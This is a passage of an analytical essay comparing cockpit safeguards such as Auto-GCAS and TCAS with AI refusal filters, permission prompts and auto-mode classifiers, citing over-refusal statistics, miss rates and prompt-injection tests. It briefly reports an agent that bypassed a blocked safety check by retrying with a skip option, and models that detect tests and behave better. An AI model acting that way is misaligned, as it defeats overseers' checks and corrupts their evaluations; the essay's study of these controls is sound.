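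Evidence has much the same weakness. Mapes's accident rates had a large effect on the Auto-GCAS decision, but he presented them to leaders who already had orders to halve accidents. Evidence explains the adoption of TCAS least well. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Safer Skies with TCAS* (1989), written 14 months after Congress had made the system compulsory, noted that no more than two equipped airliners had ever flown at the same time. Nobody could yet know how pilots, controllers and hundreds of TCAS units would affect one another.

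Congress was probably still right. A few more years of trials with two aircraft wouldn't have answered the question, and the office itself wanted airlines to equip part of the fleet early.

### What keeps a device switched on

A low nuisance rate mattered most in the adoption of Auto-GCAS. Its engineers designed the system around keeping that rate low, and squadron pilots generally came to trust it. Nuisance warnings had the opposite effect at Air Inter, which refused GPWS.

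TCAS is the main exception. Congress made it compulsory before engineers had solved its nuisance problem, but pilots still wanted to keep it. United reported that its pilots "felt naked" without TCAS when the airline's trial ended, even though the system had given them unnecessary instructions. They may have tolerated the interruptions because they often couldn't see other aircraft. Controllers, who had to deal with the unexpected climbs, were much less tolerant.

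Reducing unwanted alarms doesn't guarantee that crews will obey the remaining ones. European crews very rarely fly with TCAS off, but most of their responses to climb and descend instructions are still too slow or too weak. Crews get little practice when alarms are rare, so training has to provide it. The Staines crew disabled a stick pusher with a good recent record, and their training hadn't covered the kind of stall they were in.

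Besides trusting an automated safeguard, pilots need to know whether to follow it or the controller when the two conflict. As the Überlingen collision showed, a pilot who trusts both can still follow the wrong one.

User trust therefore matters most where users can refuse a safeguard. F-16 pilots can switch off Auto-GCAS, so its designers had to win them over. The Airbus limits spread despite pilots' objections. MCAS is the extreme case, which spread while most of its users didn't know it existed.

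A mandate can also make the later stages of adoption harder. The TCAS deadline put equipment with known problems into daily service, and some pilots switched it off. GPWS is the better model for an early mandate, because the extra time the FAA allowed separated the decision to install the device from the decision to rely on it.

### How far these cases can settle the question

Eight systems are too few to separate the effects of eight possible causes, especially as the causes often occurred together. Terrain maps had a champion, a disaster, good evidence and eventually a mandate, so nobody can say how quickly airlines would have installed them without one of these. The systems aren't fully independent either. Terrain maps grew out of GPWS, and Congress is considering ADS-B In partly because of TCAS's limits near the ground.

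Selection bias is probably a bigger problem. Most of these devices eventually succeeded, and failed ones leave fewer records. Suppose engineers proposed 40 safeguards and airlines adopted 8, of which 6 followed a disaster. Judging from those 8 alone, disasters would seem to drive adoption. But if 24 of the 32 rejected safeguards had also followed a disaster, the proportion would be 75% in both groups, and disasters would have made no visible difference. A study would have to include the rejected proposals to detect this.

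Participants also supplied much of the history. Bateman and his former manager described how they bought the Soviet maps, Mapes described his own review, and Skoog co-authored three of the studies of trust in a system he had tested. They know details nobody else could provide, but they may remember their own efforts as more decisive than they were. The people who opposed them have left fewer accounts.

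Comparisons of the same device in different places avoid some of these problems. British 727s had stick pushers, while 727s elsewhere flew without them. In the 1970s, American airlines had to install GPWS despite its unwanted alarms, but in France, where no rule required it, Air Inter was still flying without it in 1992. Pilots' trust and equipment quality can't easily explain these differences, because the technology was much the same. The most obvious difference was what the regulator required, so the case for legal compulsion is stronger than for any other single cause of installation.

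## Refusal filters and permission prompts in AI products

Safeguards in AI products interrupt people far more often than cockpit safeguards do, so users soon form an opinion of them. A programmer working with an AI agent may get more than 50 approval requests in one session, while an airline pilot in the busiest part of Europe can expect a TCAS instruction about once every nine years.

Two kinds of safeguard are common in AI products. A refusal filter screens an AI model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, such as a request for help with a biological weapon. A permission prompt asks a person to approve an AI agent's action before the agent takes it. Users generally can't turn off a refusal filter, so those who dislike it must tolerate it, apply for an exemption or use another product. Users can turn off permission prompts, and many do. Most of the detailed figures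 come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has an interest in making its safeguards look good.

### How a refusal filter works

Anthropic calls its filters "constitutional classifiers". A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, here allowed and forbidden. Engineers first write a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemicals on the most restricted list. The company then generates artificial examples from the rules and trains the classifier on them.

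The first version of Anthropic's filter used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. It cut the success rate of attempts to get forbidden help from 86% to 4.4%. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it also required 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 ordinary conversations Anthropic tested.

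The version that Anthropic described in January 2026 works in stages:

1. A "probe" checks every exchange. It reuses numbers that the model has already calculated while writing its answer, so it costs almost nothing.
2. If the probe finds the exchange suspicious, a larger classifier examines the request and the answer together.
3. The system combines the two results and decides whether to block.

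The probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to the United Nations University explainer *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*. Out of 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 would go to the larger classifier, and about 50 would end in a refusal at Anthropic's published refusal rate. The probe can be oversensitive because users never notice most of its mistakes.

### Did refusals really fall by 87%?

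Anthropic reports that the new system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% fewer than the original, and adds only about 1% to computing costs. The 87% comes from comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% measured in 2025. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the new system, also compares four designs on live traffic:

| Design | Added computing (old design = 100) | Refusals on live traffic |
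|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

By this comparison, refusals fell by about a third. But the 2025 test counted conversations, which can each contain several requests, so the two figures may not be comparable. The saving in computing is much clearer. The final design adds only an eighth as much computing as the two-stage design without a probe, though it refuses slightly more often.

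All four rates are low. Even the old design refused only about one request in 1,400. Most of those refusals could still have been mistaken, because dangerous requests are rare.

### Fable 5 and the deliberate safety margin

Anthropic accepted far more unwanted stops when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the filters deliberately block probably harmless requests to miss fewer dangerous ones. Fable 5's margin was much larger than any earlier model's, and the filters blocked almost everything in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while researchers refined the filter.

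When the filter blocked a user, an older and less capable model answered instead, which Anthropic calls a "fallback". Many of the unwanted fallbacks were nuisance alarms, because the filter was following its rules, but developers usually call every unwanted stop a "false positive".

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable to a refusal rate of 0.05% of requests, because a session can include many requests. If a filter independently stops 0.05% of requests, a session of 100 requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one stop. Without knowing how long the sessions were, readers can't use these two figures to tell how much stricter the new filters were.

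The filter also affected some users much more than the average suggests. A virologist would have run into it all day, while a novelist might never have seen it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from two independent testers. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions, and Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity.

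Complaints came mainly from these two fields. Mike Famulare, a disease modeller, reported fallbacks at the start of nearly every session, even when he typed only "hello!", according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 rerouted his routine work investigating attacks. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief saw significantly more unwanted stops than the reported 5%, often after using everyday terms such as "CVE", the standard label for a known software flaw.

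People also joked about the filters. A letter from security leaders called them a "source of humor" on launch day, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quotes an observer who joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

Anthropic restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models without showing users when this happened. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised after a backlash and made the restriction visible, and that it warned users they might see more false positives as it refined the filters. Hiding a restriction avoids interrupting users, but they can't tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's ability or the safeguard.

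### How Anthropic reduced the unwanted stops

The filters first got stricter. At the end of June, Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier that it expected to flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

In August, Anthropic updated the biology filter. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applies the figure only to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

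In the same announcement, the company promised users of Claude Code, its programming agent, about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that allows the new model, Fable 5.1, to look for software flaws, though it is still not allowed to write code to exploit them.

Professional biologists gained much less than patients and students. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

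### Over-refusal at other developers

Other companies' models have the same problem. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, looked at coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*. Interviews for the report suggest that model safeguards often restrict beneficial work in biology.

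Scale AI's *Defensive Refusal Bias* tested whether models refuse legitimate cybersecurity work, using 2,390 real examples from a competition in which American college students defend computer networks. Models tended to refuse defensive tasks that were worded like attacks, even though the students had permission to do them. Defenders and attackers discuss the same software flaws in the same words.

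Scale AI's study is limited evidence about current filters for two reasons. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, according to Promptfoo's *Defensive Refusal Bias*, and both were old by 2026. The study also covered only refusals that developers had trained into the models, whereas a separate filter can block a request the model would have answered.

### Exemptions for vetted users

A filter that reads only the conversation often can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone imitating one. If a developer also checks who the user is, it can relax the filter for some people without relaxing it for everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer exemptions on this basis.

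Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access since October 2026:

| Level | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Two weeks, but currently longer |
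| Specialized | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on power grids or flight systems | None |

Individuals must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A security firm that wants Red Team access needs recognised accreditation or similar proof. A small firm without it must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Most participants must also let Anthropic retain their data. Even after approval, the filters may block permitted work.

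Biology exemptions have moved more slowly. By September, Anthropic, in partnership with the US government, had enrolled only the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program. It now invites life scientists to apply on the product page for a later model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI limits its scheme to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety and security controls.

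These schemes are sensible for a hospital laboratory or a large security team, which can do the paperwork once and benefit every day. They help less when someone needs an answer during an attack. An independent researcher who tests systems by attacking them can't get Red Team access without joining an organisation.

### How permission prompts work

A coding agent can edit files, run commands and use other people's servers, so its mistakes are more serious than a chatbot's bad answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents at the company, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, and another in which an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

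According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked for the user's approval by default before every file change and every operating system command. Users could also permanently approve a type of command or turn off all the prompts.

A permission prompt before every command is like an alarm with its threshold set at zero, because the user still has to find the few dangerous commands among the harmless ones.

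### Do users read the prompts?

Users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). High approval is compatible with careful reading, because most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently object when a question seems worth their time, though plans may also give them more to disagree with.

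More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

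The testers were working in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, so programmers at work might be more careful. But the fall from 17% to 5% looks like the effect of repetition, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for operating-system commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The 62% figure overstates disuse, because permanently approving a harmless command is reasonable. The 25% figure is a better measure, although some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments where prompts mattered less.

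Losses at these two stages compound, as they do in a cockpit. If prompts appear in 75% of sessions and people catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands they see, the prompts stop about one dangerous command in ten. This assumes that dangerous commands are equally common in sessions with and without prompts.

### Sandboxes and automatic approval

One alternative is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can't reach anything important. This removes the need to judge each command. But Anthropic considers sandboxes hard to maintain, because users must configure each new capability, and an agent that needs the network or the rest of the computer can't stay isolated.

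In early 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, which replaces most prompts with a classifier:

1. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later.
2. For other actions, a fast classifier gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking.
3. If it says no, a slower check reasons about the action before deciding.
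4. If the second check also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the person.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action.

Anthropic reported that the fast check alone wrongly stopped 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. Adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who tells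 an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Results from other tests vary widely:

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks, tested independently | 142 | 81% |

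The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode. It used 128 requests that varied in how clearly the user specified the task, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission (81%) and wrongly stopped 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). Anthropic had already found its classifier weak on ambiguous requests. These are much harder than an ordinary day's work, so 81% is a poor estimate of the usual miss rate, and the 11% for clearly dangerous commands is probably too low.

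Even so, auto mode is very probably safer than the prompts were for most people. It blocked 89% of the commands, while the testers caught 13.6% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because an AI model graded the harm and users had chosen their own mode.

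OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs gave agents material containing hidden malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. None of the 720 attempts against each Claude model succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode added.

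Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Who pays for an unwanted stop

A biologist who puts up with a refusal filter's unwanted stops gets no personal protection from it, unlike a pilot with TCAS. The biologist loses time or gets a worse answer, while correct stops protect strangers who will never know about them. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. If that prevented an attack, the benefit was enormous, but hardly any of it went to the honest users who had put up with the filter.

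Developers also share in the costs and benefits of a refusal filter: they pay for the extra computing and may lose customers, but they avoid being the company whose model helped someone commit mass murder.

Permission prompts protect the user more directly, since the files at risk are often the user's own. The agent may also harm colleagues if it damages a shared system. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to approving each step when the agent reviews colleagues' code for him.

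When auto mode wrongly stops an action, the agent tries again, usually without needing a person's attention. A false stop rate of 0.4% would be irritating if each stop ended a long task. The agent's ability to retry on its own is probably the most useful difference from the cockpit, where the aircraft can't try a manoeuvre again while the pilot does something else.

Counts of blocked actions can't show whether a classifier's benefits to users outweigh its interruptions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include at least one block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false stop rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 actions would have about a 10% chance of a block even if the agent never did anything dangerous.

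### Do users leave because of the filters?

Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of permission prompts and were moving towards turning off the checks. There is therefore good evidence of disuse for prompts, but less evidence that refusal filters drive people to other products.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had to investigate a break-in during the summer of 2026. According to WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, commercial models refused to help because the material looked dangerous, so the team switched to GLM 5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. The work then took hours instead of days. Hugging Face called the problem "guardrail lockout" and advised other defenders to have a locally run model ready before an attack.

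Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* similarly recommends that security teams track how often models refuse and plan alternatives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions. Perla isn't a neutral source, since his business benefits when customers spread their work across several models.

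These accounts show that some demanding users switch, at least for some tasks, but not how many customers developers have lost. Price or quality may have mattered more to most of those who left. Anthropic seems to regard the complaints as a commercial problem, since it announced the reduction in unwanted stops alongside lower prices.

Some gaps in protection occur because a company fails to install a safeguard, not because users distrust it or switch it off. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

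A filter's average refusal rate can also fall because the biologists and security staff it blocks most often stop using the product, which makes the filter look better than it is. Those who switch to a model on their own computers are no longer subject to the developer's filter.

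## Which aviation lessons apply to AI safety controls

Some AI controls come directly from aviation. Auto-GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple, checked monitor replaces a complex controller's command with a safe one when the system nears a safety limit. In an F-16 the complex controller is usually a human pilot, but the US Air Force has also let AI programs fly a modified F-16 with this kind of monitor.

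Other lessons need more adjustment. A developer can measure how many interruptions users will accept, much as the Auto-GCAS engineers did. But nobody has a measure of danger in a conversation as good as height above the ground is for an aircraft. Some users also look for ways around AI safety controls, a problem that terrain doesn't pose.

### How run-time assurance works

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the arrangement. A "primary controller", which may be a person, an autopilot or a neural network, proposes a command. The monitor predicts the result and lets the command through if a safe recovery would still be possible afterwards. Otherwise it substitutes a backup command. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as a formula, which in simplified notation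 is

command carried out = *u* if *F*(*x*, *u*) is in *S*, and *b* otherwise.

Here *x* is the aircraft's current state, *u* is the proposed command, *F* predicts the state one moment later, *S* is the set of states from which the aircraft can still recover, and *b* is the backup command.

The monitor has to check whether the vehicle can still recover, because a crash can become unavoidable before the vehicle breaks any limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which hasn't hit anything but can't stop in time. If brakes can slow a car by *a* metres per second every second, the car is safe at distance *d* only while its speed *v* satisfies *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. With *a* = 8 and a wall 50 metres away, the monitor would have to start braking if the car's speed reached about 28 metres per second, or 63 mph.

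The monitor works without information about how the controller produced a command, so engineers can verify the monitor once and keep it when they replace the controller. This is very useful if the controller is a neural network that nobody can fully check. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the controller.

### AI pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight control programs. AI agents first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, with the jets reaching 1,200 mph and passing within 2,000 feet of each other, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024).

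A system from the late 1990s monitored more than 200 limits during these flights. The Air Current explains that when the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. The school upgraded the aircraft's computers for the AI tests but did not change the safety trips. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called them "disconcerting", because after a trip the situation still looks bad at first and improves slowly.

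Because the monitor stayed the same, the engineers could change almost everything else. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team altered over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. That is a good result, but the safety trips could also disconnect the AI, so the pilots' record doesn't measure how often the AI came close to a limit.

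The flights had other protections besides the monitor. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for flying a neural network in this way, limited the flights to daylight and to scenarios that engineers had already planned and simulated. In later X-62A tests, the AI also took over locking onto targets from the crew, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

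### Gentler monitors

A safety trip ends the test it interrupts. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tried a less disruptive method on the X-62A. Their monitor, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with a backup command:

command carried out = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = *e*^(−β*h*).

The margin *h* measures how far the aircraft is from being unable to recover safely, and β sets how sharply the monitor takes over. For example, if β is 1 and *h* is in seconds, the backup supplies 5% of the command at a margin of three seconds, 37% at one second and all of it at zero.

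In September 2024 a human pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights, often deliberately trying to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Guardrails kept the aircraft above the altitude floor and out of the forbidden airspace. The g-force went slightly over its limit because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the monitor's model predicted. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by taking more control away from the pilot, but they prioritized leaving the pilot some authority. Guardrails also began to act rather far from the altitude floor.

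All 14 scenarios succeeded, but with so few, the true failure rate could still be almost one in five. The flights also don't show how Guardrails would handle an AI pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a related monitor around a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

Engineers are also considering neural networks for ACAS X, because its lookup tables are too large for current aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes compressing the tables into a neural network and storing every input that the network gets wrong in a small backup table. A less accurate network needs a bigger backup table. This works because engineers can check the network against every entry in the original tables, whereas nobody can list every request that a chatbot might receive.

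### From aircraft to AI agents

The permission classifier in a coding agent works on a similar principle, but its backup is to block the action. This is usually much easier than any backup available to a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air and may have to circle. Blocking is harder when, for example, the agent is halfway through changing a live database.

Prediction is harder for an AI safety classifier than for Auto-GCAS, which can simulate a pull-up from the laws of motion. The classifier has to work out what a command will do and whether the user wanted it, and no equation predicts what a user wants.

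### Cockpit practices that developers could copy

In a study that Hobbs and colleagues date to 1995, Auto-GCAS engineers let test pilots choose the latest acceptable moment for a recovery. An AI developer could similarly find how many unwanted stops users will accept by randomly giving volunteers different filter settings for a month, then recording when they switch the safeguard off, change products or start rewording harmless requests to get past it. Each type of user should have a separate limit, since an average that suits novelists could make the product useless to virologists.

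Pilots may tolerate very few false recoveries. One pilot told researchers that a single one would probably make pilots turn Auto-GCAS off. The system also has a setting with smaller safety margins, which lets pilots fly low without nuisance recoveries but protects them less. Exemptions for vetted AI users similarly reduce protection in exchange for fewer unnecessary interventions.

Developers should also decide which requirement takes priority when two conflict, preferably before users complain. For Auto-GCAS, "do no harm" came first. For an AI agent, that rule could mean that a safeguard mustn't interrupt a database change when stopping would corrupt the data.

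The Auto-GCAS requirements include recording data about every activation. Those records are much more useful alongside exposure data, meaning how often the safeguard had a chance to act. The accident study that Mapes reviewed lacked this data. AI companies can collect it more easily because their computers can count every action automatically, but they also need to look for misses that nobody reported.

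MCAS is the best argument for telling users what a safeguard does. Users of an AI product need to know that a filter exists, what happens when it acts, and when it has acted. Publishing the filter's exact thresholds is riskier, because attackers could use them to evade it.

Training matters for AI safety controls as it did for stick pushers, which some pilots fought because they had never practised with one. In June 2026, Anthropic found that about half the active users of its command-line tool had written rules to approve some commands automatically. Many of these rules approved any program in Python or a similar language, which lets an agent do almost anything. Some of these users probably didn't realise how much they had approved. To train users, developers could occasionally show them a fake dangerous request and tell them afterwards whether they caught it. Airports already train baggage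 screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray screens.

### How many stops would be correct?

Base rates cause the same problem for AI agents as for cockpit alarms. Suppose a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful (both numbers are invented). Suppose also that the classifier performs as it did in Anthropic's tests of auto mode, wrongly stopping 0.4% of harmless actions and catching 83% of harmful ones.

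| Illustrative result | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions attempted | 0.2 | 73 |
| Correct stops | 0.17 | 61 |
| Misses | 0.03 | 12 |
| False stops | 8 | 2,920 |

Only one stop in 49 is correct. The detection figure comes from 52 cases and may be optimistic. If the classifier missed 81% of harmful actions, as Ji and colleagues found on deliberately ambiguous tasks, about one stop in 210 would be correct. For half the stops to be correct at the original detection rate, the classifier could wrongly stop no more than one harmless action in 12,000.

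A pilot would probably switch off an alarm with that record, but an AI agent can usually just retry after a false stop. If each retry takes a minute, the company uses about 48 minutes of computing for every harmful action it prevents, which is worthwhile if the action would have deleted a team's work. The same classifier would do much worse if it sent every stop to a person, because that person would see eight false stops a day and a correct one about every six days, and would soon approve everything.

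### Attackers adapt

Terrain warning and collision avoidance systems are designed on the assumption that nothing is trying to defeat them. The collision avoidance system ACAS X, for example, treats the other aircraft's accelerations as random (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). An AI safety filter, however, must stop people who are trying to get past it, such as someone seeking help with a weapon who rewords the request until it works. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a person who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

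An average miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a determined attacker will succeed. Developers have to detect repeated attempts and hire people to attack their filters. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial examples of dangerous actions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The new version also caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed in a set Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement wasn't just memorisation. But real attackers will look for weaknesses in the new version.

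The AI agent being supervised can also get around a safeguard. Auto-GCAS engineers had to allow for pilots who disliked the system, but not for an aircraft that would try to disable it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a safety check blocked an agent from releasing new software, so the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Auto mode's rules now cover this, and they also stop agents from disabling logs or changing their own permissions.

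### Other differences from aviation

Unlike Auto-GCAS, a refusal filter mostly protects people other than the user it interrupts. Tests with users can measure how much an unwanted refusal disrupts their work, but not how much protection other people should get. If users alone decided how often the filter could interrupt them, most biologists would reasonably choose never. Someone who represents the public therefore has to set a minimum level of protection.

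AI models also change much faster than aircraft. The X-62A's monitor could stay the same because new software didn't change how much stress the wings could take. Anthropic's filter begins with a probe that reads numbers from inside the model, so a new model needs a new or retrained probe. A new model's abilities can also create new dangers. European airlines had until 2015 to install the TCAS correction that followed the 2002 Überlingen collision, and a model's commercial life is far shorter than those 13 years. Checks that examine an agent's actions from outside the model should need less rework, which is a good reason to use them where possible.

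Aviation also has an agreed measure of danger. Katz and colleagues estimate that jet airliners currently risk about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. Engineers built models of aircraft encounters from nine months of US radar data, and they can test a safeguard in huge numbers of simulated encounters. Earlier simulations suggested that the collision-avoidance system TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and by a factor of 62 if both do and their crews respond.

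Nobody can produce comparable numbers for a biological weapons filter, because there is no standard unit of exposure and, fortunately, no long series of disasters to count. A question about growing bacteria may also be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. When Anthropic compared real coding sessions, it had an AI model grade harm from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage such as deleting rows from a working database. That scale is sensible within one company, but another company could use 7 to mean something quite different.

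A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars misled regulators in a similar way before 2015 by detecting emissions tests and reducing pollution only during them. Developers can make tests more realistic and examine real sessions, but they can't be sure that a model's good behaviour will continue. This strengthens the case for run-time controls, because a monitor that checks every action doesn't depend on the model behaving well. The monitor's own test results could still be misleading if the harmful actions in the tests are easier to spot than real ones.

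### Should preventing harm still come last?

Auto-GCAS's designers ranked "do not impede" above preventing crashes. That order made sense because pilots could switch the system off and a miss would normally destroy only one aircraft. Neither reason applies to a filter against biological weapons, because its users can't switch it off and a single miss might contribute to thousands of deaths. Hobbs and colleagues give a lift door as an example of the opposite priority. The door should almost never fail to detect a person in the way, even if this causes more false alarms, because passengers can usually take the stairs.

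There are still serious reasons to follow the aviation order. People who find a filter unbearable can move to a model without one, as some security teams have done. Blocking a vaccine researcher or a hospital laboratory can lead to deaths, although nobody will ever be able to identify the victims. People can also justify almost any restriction by saying it might prevent a catastrophe.

A filter that used ACAS X's rule for weighing an alert against a collision would block a request whenever the expected harm this prevented was greater than the cost of the stop. Suppose an unwanted stop costs $10 and a catastrophe $100 billion. The filter should then block any request if doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 10 billion. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so a cautious company could end up blocking most requests about biology, as Anthropic did when it launched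 Fable 5.

The case for a strict filter depends on how much blocking an answer reduces the danger. If the same answer is in a textbook or available from an unfiltered model, blocking it achieves very little, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Strict filters make most sense for help that is both very dangerous and hard to get elsewhere.

The ranking should therefore depend on the harm. For ordinary coding mistakes, the aviation order is right, because people will remove the safeguards from an agent that constantly stops. For a short, carefully defined list of requests that could lead to mass deaths, prevention should outrank convenience, with exemptions for vetted researchers. "Do no harm" should stay at the top in both cases. Auto mode already has "hard deny" rules that always block sending a user's code or passwords to an outside party, so anyone who wants to do this must leave auto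 mode or run the command personally.

### Who reports and investigates failures?

Six weeks before TWA flight 514 hit Mount Weather in 1974, a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. They told their airline, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. In 1976 NASA started a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally doesn't punish people for accidental violations that they report promptly. The NTSB investigates after a crash. It can't make rules, but it is independent of both the airlines and the FAA, so it could fault the FAA for the 2025 Washington collision.

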